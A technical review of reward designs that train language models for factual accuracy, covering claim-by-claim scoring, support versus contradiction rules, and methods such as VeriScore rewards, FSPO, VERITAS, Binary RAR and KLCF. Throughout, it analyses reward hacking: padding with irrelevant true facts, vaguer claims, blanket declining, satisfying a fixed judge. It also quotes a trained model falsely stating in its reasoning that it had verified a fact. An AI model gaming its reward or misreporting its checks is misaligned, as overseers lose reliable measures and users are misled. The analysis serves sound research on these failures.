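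Whether a method is wrong depends on what the problem is for. One problem gave a 32-digit number and asked for the six consecutive primes whose product it is. The model took the sixth root, about 200,162, and tried nearby primes until their product matched. Ren and colleagues classify this as a shortcut because the problem was meant to test number theory. The matching product does prove the answer, since a number has only one prime factorisation. The method is therefore fine for someone who only wants the primes, but a trainer who wanted to teach number theory would have rewarded the wrong method.

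The panel's judgments are also rough. The panel agreed with experts on 75% of 300 solutions, but it missed 39% of the shortcuts the experts had found and wrongly flagged 17% of the sound solutions. Its rates are lower bounds only where shortcuts are common, though Ren and colleagues conclude that all of them are. At these error rates, misses and false alarms cancel out when about 30% of solutions take shortcuts, and below that the panel would flag too many. The 37.4% may therefore well be an underestimate, while the 8.2% could be too high. The false-alarm rate must be lower on easy problems, though, because at 17% the panel would have flagged far more than the 2.2% it did.

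Ren and colleagues also told three of the stronger models not to use shortcuts, and let them say if they couldn't solve a problem rigorously. Under the strictest instructions, the share of flagged solutions fell from 22.3% to 6.9%, accuracy fell from 41.5% to 33.3%, and the models declined 22.5% of the problems. Most of the lost accuracy had come from shortcuts, but the share of answers that were both correct and sound also fell, from 34.7% to 31.3%. A training reward that penalised shortcuts might also suppress some sound solutions.

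## Scoring factual answers claim by claim

For most factual answers, the nearest substitute for a chess engine or a worked solution is a collection of documents, called the evidence set, and a judge that reads them. In the usual procedure, a language model splits the answer into claims that can be checked separately. A search then retrieves documents for each claim, and the judge decides whether those documents support it.

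Suppose someone asks about the small-town bridge, and the policy writes "The bridge, which opened in 1937, carries Mill Road over the river." This sentence makes two claims, the opening date and the road. If the town archive says the bridge opened in 1934 and confirms the road, the judge rejects the date and accepts the road. The answer's factual precision, the share of its claims that the judge finds supported, is 50%.

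The evidence set replaces only part of a reference solution. A worked solution to $2x + 3 = 7$ shows which statements are true, what order they come in and when the work is finished. Documents help mainly with the first. Facts about a bridge have no fixed order, so a scorer can't compare the policy's third sentence with an expert's third step the way SRL does. There is also usually no list of the facts a good answer must contain. An algebra attempt that stops at "2x = 4" is clearly incomplete, but an answer that gives only the bridge's name has a precision of 100%. EG-GRPO avoids this problem because its questions come with a list of facts, which most questions lack.

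### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Researchers first developed claim checking to measure models, and only later to train them. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, defined the score of an answer $y$ with claims $\mathcal{A}_y$ as

$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}_y|} \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}_y} \mathbb{1}[\mathcal{C} \text{ supports } a]$$

where $\mathcal{C}$ is a chosen source of knowledge and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't. The score therefore measures agreement with a source, which may itself be wrong. It also rests on three assumptions: that nobody would dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the source doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because these come reasonably close to meeting all three.

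Min and colleagues had people check biographies of 183 individuals by three systems of the time. ChatGPT scored 58.3%, and Perplexity, which could search the web, scored only 71.5%. Two patterns in the errors matter for training. ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. Precision also fell towards the end of an answer for all three systems, so a policy could raise its score by stopping early. The score doesn't penalise this, and it leaves out prompts the model declines to answer. Checking one biography by hand cost about $4, so they also built an automatic version, whose estimates for whole systems came within two percentage points of the human scores.

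SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, extended the method to other subjects by searching Google instead of Wikipedia. It also rewrites vague claims so that they make sense alone, and drops those it considers irrelevant. To discourage short answers, Wei and colleagues combined precision $P$ with a rough measure of completeness:

$$R_K = \min\left(\frac{S}{K}, 1\right), \qquad F_1@K = \frac{2PR_K}{P + R_K}$$

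Here $S$ is the number of supported claims and $K$ is the number that counts as enough. With $K = 20$, an answer with 10 supported claims out of 10 scores 0.67, and one with 40 out of 50 scores 0.89. The score depends heavily on $K$. According to *HalluLens* (2025), GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 on SAFE's benchmark with $K = 64$ and 66.4 with $K = 178$. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, at 92.8%, but scored only 73.5 with $K = 64$ because it wrote fewer facts. $K$ stands in for the missing list, but it sets only how many facts an answer needs, so any true facts count toward it.

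How a model splits an answer into claims also affects the score. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) found that SAFE could turn one sentence about Longwood House into four claims: that it is a place, a Napoleonic museum, one of the best such museums, and one of the best in the world. If all four are true and the answer's only other claim is a false date, its precision is 80%. Counting the sentence as one claim would lower that to 50%.

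VeriScore extracts only claims that someone could plausibly check, each describing a single event or state. It skips opinions, advice and fiction, and uses neighbouring sentences to replace pronouns such as "he" with names. Annotators preferred SAFE's list of claims to VeriScore's in only 26 of 360 comparisons. After extraction, VeriScore uses each claim as a search query and gives the judge up to ten results. A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it. Claims that the results contradict and claims that they leave unresolved both count as unsupported, which creates problems discussed in the next section.

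Some statements lose their meaning when a model splits them. One answer said that Chuck Norris's victory in a 1968 karate championship "solidified" his reputation as a martial artist. A judge might find support for both the victory and the reputation without establishing that one solidified the other. Keeping the sentence whole preserves the connection but makes the claim harder to check. Song and colleagues found that claims from general explanatory answers averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for claims from biographies. Models that did well in one subject didn't always do well in another, so a designer who trains on biographies should test on other kinds of question too.

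VeriScore remains in use. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) adopted it as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

### Turning the measure into a reward

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), at Meta, turned VeriScore into a reward for reinforcement learning, partly because existing reasoning models did badly on facts. DeepSeek-R1 averaged 44.7% precision on six benchmarks of long answers, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, the corresponding model without reasoning training. Chen and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code neglects factual accuracy.

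Their reward for an answer $y$ to a question $x$ is

$$\mathcal{R}(y \mid x) = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[y \text{ is better than the base model's answer}]$$

where $T$ is the number of claims in the answer and $F$ is the number that VeriScore finds supported. The first term rewards precision, the second detail and the third relevance. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set how much detail and relevance count. A response in the wrong format gets −1. For the third term, the base model (the model before this training) writes its own answer to the question and then judges which of the two is better.

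The table shows the reward without the relevance term for three possible answers, using natural logarithms.

| Answer | $\lambda = 0$ | $\lambda = 0.01$ | $\lambda = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 claims, all supported | 0.91 | 0.93 | 1.15 |
| 50 claims, 40 supported | 0.78 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| 50 claims, all supported but irrelevant | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.37 |

With $\lambda = 0$, the short answer scores higher than the detailed one, and the irrelevant answer scores higher than both. A relevance bonus of 0.1 raises the detailed answer's score only to 0.88, which is still the lowest of the three. If these were the three attempts in a group, training would make the irrelevant answer more likely and the other two less likely. The detail term lifts the detailed answer above the short one only if $\lambda$ is above about 0.095, and it raises the irrelevant answer's score even more.

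The formula also determines when it pays to add a claim. Suppose $\lambda = 0$ and the policy considers one more claim, which has a probability $p$ of being supported. Adding it raises the expected reward if

$$\frac{F + p}{T + 2} > \frac{F}{T + 1}, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > \frac{F}{T+1}$$

So a claim is worth adding if its probability of being supported exceeds the answer's current precision score. After ten supported claims out of ten, the next one needs a probability above 91%, while after five out of ten, 46% is enough. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the first threshold falls to about 82%. The reward therefore encourages a policy to leave out its weakest claims, but the certainty required depends on the answer's current score, so a guess that would lower the reward for a good answer can raise it for a poor one.

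*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) uses a reward that subtracts a constant $\epsilon$ for every claim, to stop the policy from adding many doubtful ones. If each true claim adds 1, including a claim raises the expected reward whenever its probability of being true exceeds $\epsilon$, regardless of the rest of the answer. The designer would therefore be able to set how sure the policy has to be by choosing $\epsilon$.

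The original VeriScore was also too slow for reinforcement learning, which needs thousands of checks. It took about two minutes to check an answer. Chen and colleagues reduced this to under five seconds by running the extraction, searches and verdicts in parallel. The checker alone used 32 high-end GPUs.

### Results for an 8B model

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 7,000 questions written by another model. They first used 3,000 of these to train the model to imitate its own most precise answers, including the reasoning before them. They then trained it on the other 4,000 with GRPO, with four attempts at each question. The reward applied to the contents of the answer, not to the reasoning.

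The table gives averages over the six benchmarks. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to the base model's. DPO, or direct preference optimisation, trains a model on pairs of finished answers. Here, one answer in each pair has higher precision than the other.

| Training | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50% |
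| Imitation | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| Imitation, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| Imitation, then GRPO with the new reward | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

Unsupported claims fell by about half, from 22.1 to 10.8 per answer. DPO reached almost the same precision, so the new method's main advantage was that its answers remained useful. Results varied around these averages. On biographies, precision rose from 25.9% to 47.1%, which still left more than half of the claims unsupported. The win rate ranged from 65.2% on one benchmark to 47.1% on another.

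Chen and colleagues added the relevance term because of a problem in early experiments. When they asked one model who Leon Wildes was, it answered that he was an immigration attorney, that details of his work weren't readily available, and that it could provide more information on immigration law. It then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The answer was precise and detailed but nearly useless to someone who wanted to know about Wildes.

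They tested the parts of the reward separately:

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail ($\lambda = 0.01$) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance ($\mu = 0.1$) | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three ($\lambda = 0.01$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
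| All three ($\lambda = 0.1$, $\mu = 0.1$) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

The second row of trained results shows the clearest case of reward hacking. Rewarding detail as well as precision improved both measures, yet GPT-4o preferred the resulting answers only 36.9% of the time. When Chen and colleagues read them, they found more general statements that were true but less relevant to the question. A designer who tracked only precision and the number of supported facts would have judged this model the best.

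The policy trained with reinforcement learning on precision alone wrote more supported claims than the untrained model, although Chen and colleagues warn that such a reward may lead to much shorter answers. Its total fell only from about 46 claims to 40, because it dropped so many unsupported ones. Imitating precise answers, by contrast, reduced the number of supported claims by a quarter. The $+1$ in the denominator of the reward may have helped prevent very short answers, since an answer with one supported claim and no others earns only 0.5.

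The main model uses only precision and relevance, with $\lambda = 0$, so the detail term did not affect the headline results. The small relevance bonus seems to have been enough in practice, even though it can't offset the detailed answer's lower precision in the worked example. One model's four attempts at the same question probably differ less in precision than the three invented answers do, so a bonus of 0.1 can change the order of the attempts more often.

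Chen and colleagues did not have humans check these results, citing the cost. Llama-3.3-70B extracted and verified claims during training, while VeriScore's own fine-tuned models did so in the final tests. But both followed the same procedure, so a policy that had learned to phrase claims in a way that search results easily support would score well on both.

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) tried the same form of reward with less computing power and didn't reproduce the joint gain in precision and detail. In one run of 400 training steps, the average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718. In another, a judge preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's in about a third of cases. This is weak evidence against the method, because the study trained a small set of added weights, while Chen and colleagues trained the full model. It does suggest the method may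 need a lot of computing power to work.

One of the sample answers also shows that a claim checker can miss false statements in a model's reasoning. The untrained model wrote that John Watts had founded Bellevue Hospital in New York on April 26, 1738. The trained model gave 1736 and named no founder, which looks like an improvement. But while reasoning about the hospital's address, it wrote, "This information should be correct, as I've verified it before." It had no search tool and had verified nothing. The reward covered only the claims in the answer, so this statement was not penalized.

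### Checking the reasoning against evidence

One response is to check the reasoning too. Li and Ng (2025), in *The Hallucination Dilemma*, examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 answered correctly and DeepSeek-R1 did not, and traced most of R1's errors to incorrect reasoning. Their method, Factuality-aware Step-wise Policy Optimization (FSPO), treats each sentence of the reasoning as a step. It uses questions paired with answers and relevant Wikipedia passages, but the policy receives only the question. A verifier, which also receives the passages, scores each sentence 1 if the passages imply it, −1 if they contradict it, and 0 otherwise. The reward for an attempt is the average of these scores, plus 1 if the final answer is correct.

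FSPO then changes the direction of training for individual sentences. Suppose a question asks where a film's director was born, and the policy makes two attempts:

| | Sentence scores | Final answer | Reward | Group advantage | Advantage of each sentence after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt | 1, 1, −1 | Right | 1.33 | +1 | +1, +1, −1 |
| Second attempt | 1, 0, −1 | Wrong | 0 | −1 | +1, −1, −1 |

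Ordinary GRPO would reinforce the false sentence in the first attempt and penalise the true one in the second. FSPO reverses the sign of the advantage for both sentences. Sentences that score 0 keep the advantage of the whole attempt.

The reversal keeps the size of the advantage, so if one attempt has an advantage of −1.5 and another +0.2, a true sentence gets +1.5 in the first and only +0.2 in the second. The policy therefore learns most from true sentences in its worst attempts, even if those sentences didn't help answer the question.

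Averaging the scores also discourages the policy from expressing doubt. Four sentences that the passages support have an average score of 1. If the policy adds "Let me check that date", which scores 0, the average falls to 0.8. The lower score may be worth accepting if the pause leads to a correct answer, but if the answer doesn't change, the policy earns a higher reward by leaving the pause out. This could contribute to the loss of hesitation seen in self-distillation, although Li and Ng didn't test for it.

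Li and Ng trained on 2,000 such questions and about 8,000 mathematics problems with ordinary outcome rewards. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of truthful answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, rose from 38.2% to 58.4%. Accuracy rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA and from 65.2% to 89.5% on the GSM8K mathematics problems. These figures compare FSPO with the model before this training, so they don't isolate the effect of checking sentences. Li and Ng also plot accuracy on MATH-500 and HaluEval-QA during training, where FSPO stays ahead of both GRPO with outcome rewards and GRPO with the same sentence scores but no reversal of signs.

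FSPO's gain on HaluEval-QA may come partly from learning to respond properly. The model has to choose which of two answers is correct, so guessing would score about 50%. One of the reasoning models that Li and Ng tested scored 11.6%, which suggests that many responses failed for reasons other than choosing the wrong answer, such as not following the required format.

### Rewarding search agents for using what they find

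A search agent retrieves its own evidence, so a scorer can check whether the agent uses that evidence. VERITAS, from October 2025, rewards the agent for doing so. (The VERITAS paper is a different *Beyond Correctness* from the one that used step scores to select training examples.) The paper, from Amazon Web Services and several universities, defines three checks: the search query should follow from the thought before it, the thought after a search should make proper use of what the agent found, and the agent's last thought should support its final answer.

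The reward gives a correct final answer a weight of 1, the use of retrieved documents 0.05, and the link between the last thought and the answer 0.02. It leaves out the first check because existing agents already did well on it. To judge the use of documents, the researchers trained a 14B model to reproduce Claude 3.7 Sonnet's verdicts. It agreed with one author's judgments on 91 of 100 examples. The check on the link between the last thought and the answer simply looks for the answer's text in that thought, so a policy can pass it by writing the answer there first.

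The table gives averages over seven sets of questions for a 7B agent. The VERITAS rows use only the reward for using documents.

| Training | Answers correct | Thoughts that use the documents properly |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome rewards | 43.1% | 60.8% |
| Outcome rewards and a reward for format | 43.6% | 36.3% |
| VERITAS, with the check from the start | 43.3% | 76.6% |
| VERITAS, with the check added gradually after the first pass through the data | 44.7% | 69.7% |

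Answer accuracy reveals little about the reasoning. For example, the format reward slightly improved accuracy, but the use of documents fell sharply because the agent often went straight from one search to the next without discussing what it had found.

Adding the check gradually gave the best accuracy. Three runs scored 44.2%, 44.6% and 44.5%, so the gain over outcome rewards is small but fairly steady. In the run that used the check from the start, accuracy was no lower than with outcome rewards alone and the use of documents improved far more, although the study describes this run as reward hacking. A designer who cares about readable, grounded reasoning might prefer using the check from the start.

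A better reason to be careful about the 76.6% is that the researchers used the same 14B judge for the training reward and for later evaluation. They compared its judgments with human ones before reinforcement learning, and the policy may since have learned to write thoughts that this judge accepts. An independent judge would help settle this. Even a perfect judge would show only that a thought agrees with the retrieved documents, so an agent that accurately repeated a mistake from a web page would pass.

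### Crediting the words that make the claim

In the Meta study, every token of an answer gets the same advantage, so training also reinforces the false claims in any answer that scores above its group's average. Several methods from 2026 are meant to correct this by tracing the verdict on each claim back to the words that express it.

*BALTO* (2026) gives a positive label to the tokens of a supported claim, but a negative label only to the faulty part of an unsupported one. In the bridge example, it would penalise "1937" but not "The bridge". If two claims share a token and one is false, the negative label takes priority. Penalising only the faulty words should help, because a policy that learned to avoid the whole sentence might also omit the correct information about the road. But it requires a second judgment about which words are at fault, and that judgment can also be wrong.

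*FARCA* (2026) combines the advantage of the whole answer with the verdict on each claim, and gives more weight to verdicts it rates as reliable. It reports that this regularly reverses the advantage of false claims in good answers and of true claims in bad ones. This confirms that the feedback reaches the intended words, but doesn't show whether the answers become more accurate.

There is more direct evidence on a simpler question, whether a reward that reflects individual claims works better than one verdict on the whole answer. *Mitigating Hallucination in Financial Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Fine-Grained Knowledge Verification* (2026) compared the two in training Qwen3-8B to answer financial questions from retrieved documents. One version of the model received a reward of 1 for an answer with no factual errors and 0 for any other. The other received a reward that reflected its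 errors in more detail. The second version stayed closer to the documents, and its training was more stable. This makes sense for long answers, because an all-or-nothing reward treats one mistake among thirty claims the same as thirty mistakes. The result comes from a single model in a field where the documents usually contain the answer. It may not apply to other all-or-nothing rewards, such as Binary RAR, which treats missing evidence differently.

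In 55% of the errors that remained in the financial answers, the model had left out an important date or period that the documents contained. Another 28% involved wrong times, such as confusing fiscal and calendar years, and 17% involved numbers, mostly imprecise rounding. Claim checking is naturally weak at catching omissions. "Revenue rose 8%" is easier to support than "Revenue rose 8% in the third quarter", because some document probably reports an 8% rise in some period. A policy can therefore improve its precision by making its claims vaguer, and a reader may not notice what is missing.

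## Handling claims that the evidence does not settle

A claim checker may find no support for a claim either because a document contradicts it or because no document mentions it. Suppose the policy writes that the small-town bridge opened in 1937 and that its designer had trained as a shipbuilder. The town archive gives the opening year as 1934 and doesn't mention the designer. The date is wrong, but the designer may well have trained as a shipbuilder. VeriScore counts both claims as unsupported, so a policy trained on it receives the same penalty for each.

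### Coverage and the three verdicts

To separate these cases, a judge needs three verdicts. *LLMpedia* (2026), which writes out a language model's encyclopedic knowledge and then checks it, gives its judge these definitions:

- **Supported:** the evidence states the claim, or the claim follows directly from it.
- **Contradicted:** the evidence contains a positive statement that is incompatible with the claim, such as a founding date of 1920 when the claim gives 1850.
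- **Not settled:** the evidence doesn't address the claim, or addresses only part of it.

The judge's instructions include a strict rule, with three worked examples, that a claim never counts as contradicted just because the documents don't address it. *LLMpedia* warns that without this rule, a judge confuses missing evidence with contradiction, which raises the measured rate of false claims and hides the difference between a mistake and a gap in the documents.

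Coverage is the share of relevant claims that the evidence can settle either way. The archive settles the bridge's date but not its designer's training, so its coverage of that sentence is 50%. Coverage varies a great deal by subject. Wikipedia might settle nearly every claim in a biography of a president and very few in one of a town councillor. (Studies of abstention use the same word for the share of questions that a model answers.)

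### Two rules for the third verdict

A designer can use a support rule, which gives credit only to claims that the evidence supports, as VeriScore does, or a contradiction rule, which gives credit to every claim that the evidence doesn't contradict.

Suppose an answer makes ten claims. The evidence supports six, contradicts one and leaves three unsettled. Two of the unsettled claims are false and one is true, but the judge cannot know this. The table shows how each rule scores the answer and what happens when the policy deletes claims. It assumes the documents are right about the claims they settle.

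| Answer | Support rule | Contradiction rule | Claims actually true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten claims | 60% | 90% | 70% |
| Without the contradicted claim | 67% | 100% | 78% |
| Without the contradicted and unsettled claims | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Once the contradicted claim is gone, the contradiction rule gives full marks to an answer that still contains two false claims. Removing them would not raise the policy's score, and the policy could invent three more details that the documents don't address and still score 100%.

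The support rule rewards the policy as much for deleting the true claim as for deleting a false one, because removing any one of the three unsettled claims raises the score from 67% to 75%. Over many answers, the policy learns to leave out whatever the documents don't record, including facts it would have stated correctly.

If people checked a sample of unsettled claims and found a third of them true, the designer could give each unsettled claim a third of a point. The ten-claim answer would then score 70%, which is correct. But every unsettled claim would still earn the same credit, so the reward would not favor true ones over false ones. The share of unsettled claims that are true would also change as the policy trained, so people would have to keep checking samples.

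### What a false claim costs

Under the contradiction rule, a false claim lowers the reward only if the evidence covers it and the judge notices. Let $c$ be the chance that the evidence contains something that contradicts the claim, $d$ the chance that the judge notices if it does, and $L$ the reward lost when that happens. Then

$$\text{expected penalty} = L \cdot c \cdot d$$

With a judge that notices 80% of contradictions, a false claim on a subject with 90% coverage has an expected penalty of $0.72L$. With 20% coverage, the expected penalty is $0.16L$, less than a quarter as much. Training therefore penalises the policy's inventions less often on the obscure subject, and this affects what the policy learns even if it never calculates the penalties. A perfect judge would raise the expected penalty there only to $0.20L$, so when documents are scarce, finding more of them helps much more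 than improving the judge.

The support rule has the opposite problem, because a true claim earns credit only if the evidence covers it. Under Meta's continuous reward without its detail term, if a policy has six supported claims out of ten, adding another raises the expected reward only if that claim has more than a 55% chance of being supported. If the evidence covers half of the true statements on a subject, even a claim to which the policy assigns a 100% chance of being true has only a 50% chance of being supported, so adding it does not raise the expected reward.

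Some designers make the contradiction rule all-or-nothing, so that a single contradiction reduces the reward for the whole answer from 1 to 0. Suppose an answer has a chance $q$ of passing, and the policy considers adding a claim that is true with probability $p$. If the judge makes no false accusations and catches each error independently, the chance of passing becomes

$$q\,\big(1 - (1 - p)\,c\,d\big)$$

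This can never be higher than $q$, so the reward never favours adding a claim, however high the policy's confidence in it. An answer with no claims is certain to pass, so something outside the reward has to keep the answers informative.

A designer can look for these effects by tracking the share of unsettled claims throughout training. If contradictions become rarer while unsettled claims become more common, the policy may be shifting its fabrications to subjects the documents don't cover. Checking some of the unsettled claims by hand would help show whether this is happening.

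### Binary RAR

In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (October 2025), Chen, Asai and colleagues trained models with the all-or-nothing version. Their Binary Retrieval-Augmented Reward (Binary RAR) is 1 if a judge finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. The judge, Qwen3-32B, reads the whole answer alongside eight passages instead of checking each claim separately, which makes the reward two to four times faster to compute than a VeriScore reward.

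The abstract says that an answer earns a reward of 1 only when it is "entirely factually correct". But the instructions tell the judge to give 1 even if the answer contains information missing from the documents, as long as the documents don't contradict it. The nine-claim answer above would therefore earn 1 despite its two false claims.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B. Two benchmarks test long answers, one on biographies and one on a wider range of subjects. Two others test short answers: PopQA, which asks about people and things of varying fame, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. AlpacaEval measures how often a language model rates the answers to general requests above another model's.

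| Training | Unsupported claims in long answers | Wrong short answers | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Continuous VeriScore reward | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Binary RAR | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

The paper reports that training with Binary RAR lowered the model's AlpacaEval score by 1.4%, while training with the continuous reward lowered it by 22.8%. The two rewards differ by only three points on long answers, so Binary RAR's main advantages are in short answers and general usefulness. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the continuous reward, because Chen, Asai and colleagues appear to have left out the relevance term that Meta added to keep answers useful.

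For long answers, the paper's introduction reports a fall from 76.2% to 45.8%, while its results section reports 61.9% to 37.5%. Both are correct because the introduction uses only the biographies, while the results section averages them with the other benchmark, where the rate fell from 47.6% to 29.2%. The relative reductions on the two benchmarks are 39.9% and 38.7%, which average to the 39.3% in the abstract. The abstract also claims "44.4% and 21.7% fewer" wrong answers on PopQA and GPQA, but these are percentage points. The relative reductions are about 62% and 43%.

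In the long-answer tests, the policy that Chen, Asai and colleagues trained with the contradiction rule mostly deleted claims that the evidence didn't support. The average biography shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, while the number of supported claims hardly changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. This is evidence that the policy didn't learn to invent things the documents don't mention. It was tested with the support rule, so merely replacing contradicted claims with unsettled ones would not have improved its results. Some of the deleted claims may have been true, but this test doesn't measure how many.

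The trained model gives fewer wrong short answers largely because it often declines to answer. "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it earns the same reward as a correct answer. The model declined 55.2% of the PopQA questions. It still had the knowledge, since its accuracy was 20.6% when it had to answer every question, compared with 20.2% before training.

The reward never favours adding a claim, so the penalty for drifting from the original model keeps the answers detailed. In one experiment with a penalty weight of 0.001, the policy earned the reward by writing very short, uninformative answers, which a weight of 0.003 prevented. The main 8B model was trained with 0.001 and did not have this problem, so a designer probably has to find the right weight for each model. Chen, Asai and colleagues also set a rule to stop training if any general benchmark fell by more than 10%, so the small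 loss on AlpacaEval partly reflects when they stopped.

They also tried scoring the contradiction rule as a percentage, which gives the ten-claim answer 90%. The policy then produced correct but less relevant statements, and its AlpacaEval score fell. This is the padding problem again. The all-or-nothing version avoids it because harmless additions can't make up for a contradiction.

### How the training data raises coverage

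The training prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. For each prompt, Chen, Asai and colleagues searched Google using the response recorded in the conversation and kept up to ten of the pages they found. They call this response the ground truth, although a chatbot wrote it. Its mistakes matter less than they would in an answer key because they use it only to find documents.

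The evidence pages cover what the recorded response talked about, so a policy that makes the same points gets a thorough check. If the policy makes other points, the pages are less likely to cover them, and a fabricated claim is more likely to pass.

They also dropped every prompt for which they found fewer than three documents, because such thin evidence often can't settle whether a claim is true. This is sensible because a reward that hardly ever detects an error would teach the policy very little. But it also means that $c$ is higher in training than in use, and that the policy gets little practice on the questions where inventions are hardest to detect. The benchmark with the wider range of subjects emphasises rare ones, so the improvement there suggests that some restraint carries over. However, the test could credit a claim only if it found a supporting document.

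A later test by another group found much smaller benefits. *Only Say What You Know* trained several models with Binary RAR as a baseline for its own method. The table shows averages over five long-answer benchmarks. As in SAFE, completeness compares the number of supported claims with an expected number, and the combined score balances completeness with precision.

| Model | Precision | Completeness | Combined score |
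|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-8B with Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with Binary RAR | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |

The training changed Qwen3-8B very little. Its precision on biographies went from 30.7% to 29.6%, whereas the original results imply a rise from 23.8% to 54.2%. Llama improved, but by stating more supported facts, which is the opposite of what the original study found. These differences may arise partly because researchers have less reason to tune a rival's method than their own, and because the two groups used different search and judging set-ups. Still, the gap for Qwen3-8B is so large on the same kind of question that a designer shouldn't count on the original figures.

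### Measuring what an answer leaves out

Neither rule penalises omissions directly, and under the judge's instructions for Binary RAR, leaving information out is not an error. Penalising omissions requires a list of facts the answer should contain. Experts could write such a list, but it would include facts the model never learned, and rewarding the model for stating those encourages guessing.

Li, Wang and colleagues (September 2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, build a checklist for each question from what the model already knows. In their method, KLCF, they sample eight answers from the base model, split them into claims, and check each claim against a copy of Wikipedia. They then remove duplicates and minor details from the supported claims to form the checklist. For a 14B model, this reduced an average of 38 supported claims to a checklist of 11.

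During training, a judge marks each item on the checklist as consistent with the policy's answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Two rewards follow from the counts:

$$R_{\text{recall}} = \frac{N_{\text{consistent}}}{N_{\text{consistent}} + N_{\text{contradictory}} + N_{\text{missing}}}, \qquad R_{\text{precision}} = \frac{N_{\text{consistent}}}{N_{\text{consistent}} + N_{\text{contradictory}}}$$

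Suppose a checklist has eight items, and an answer gets five right, contradicts one and omits two. Its recall is 5/8 (0.63) and its precision is 5/6 (0.83). Deleting the mistake raises precision to 1 and leaves recall unchanged, while deleting a correct item lowers recall to 0.50. The policy can therefore no longer gain by deleting everything it is unsure about.

The checklist can't be used to judge claims outside it, so Li and colleagues added a second model that estimates, without searching, whether each claim in an answer is true. They trained it on the base model's supported and contradicted claims. They left claims that Wikipedia didn't settle out of both the checklist and the training data, to avoid teaching the model that undocumented claims are false. But the model still has to score such claims when the policy makes them, using patterns from claims that Wikipedia does settle, so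 an invented claim that resembles a well-documented truth could score highly.

The table shows what each part contributed in training Qwen2.5-14B. The precision and completeness scores come from a benchmark of questions based on Wikipedia, where an answer with 32 supported claims counts as complete. The win rate, from another benchmark, is how often GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers to the base model's.

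| Reward for facts | Precision | Completeness | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 43.5% | 66.1% | – |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truth estimates, equally weighted | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |
| Truth estimates only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |

With the truth estimates alone, the policy became precise by saying much less. The checklist alone led to answers that GPT-4.1 rated highly but that were no more accurate. Using both improved precision by nearly 12 points without reducing completeness.

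A simpler reward achieves part of this. Li and colleagues started from a version of the 14B model that had learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1, and compared KLCF with a reward for precision and the number of claims. Completeness was 61.6% with the simpler reward and 66.3% with KLCF, while precision was 56.8% with the simpler reward and 59.7% with KLCF. The checklist therefore seems to help, but by less than a comparison with the untrained model suggests. The test also counts any supported claim, so it can't show whether KLCF made the model include the facts that matter most.

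The checklist can't include anything the base model failed to mention in eight attempts, so the method doesn't penalise omissions the model always makes. Li and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the base model's knowledge may reinforce its gaps and mistakes. They defend the choice by saying that the aim is to get the model to express what it has learned, not to teach it new facts. The method is therefore better suited to training honesty than to teaching expertise.

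Customer support presents a similar problem when the reference is a human operator's reply, because the operator may have information the model can't look up. Suppose an operator phones the bank and then writes that a refund will arrive on Friday. A model rewarded for covering everything in that reply would learn to promise dates it can't verify. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) avoids this by rewarding coverage only of the operator's claims that the model's own sources can verify. It scores precision against the evidence the model retrieved.

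### When the key is wrong

The examples so far have assumed that the documents are right about whatever they settle, which may not hold when a page is outdated. If a footballer has changed clubs since someone saved a copy of Wikipedia, a policy that names the new club contradicts the evidence and loses reward for a true claim. Because the saved copy of Wikipedia that came with FActScore was out of date, Li and colleagues replaced it with one from July 2025. A designer could also tell the judge the date of each document, so that an old page doesn't settle claims about things that change.

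Such errors do the most damage under an all-or-nothing reward. One wrong verdict fails the whole answer, as it does when the reward is the minimum of the step scores, and longer answers are more likely to receive one. This is another way training can push the policy toward shorter answers.

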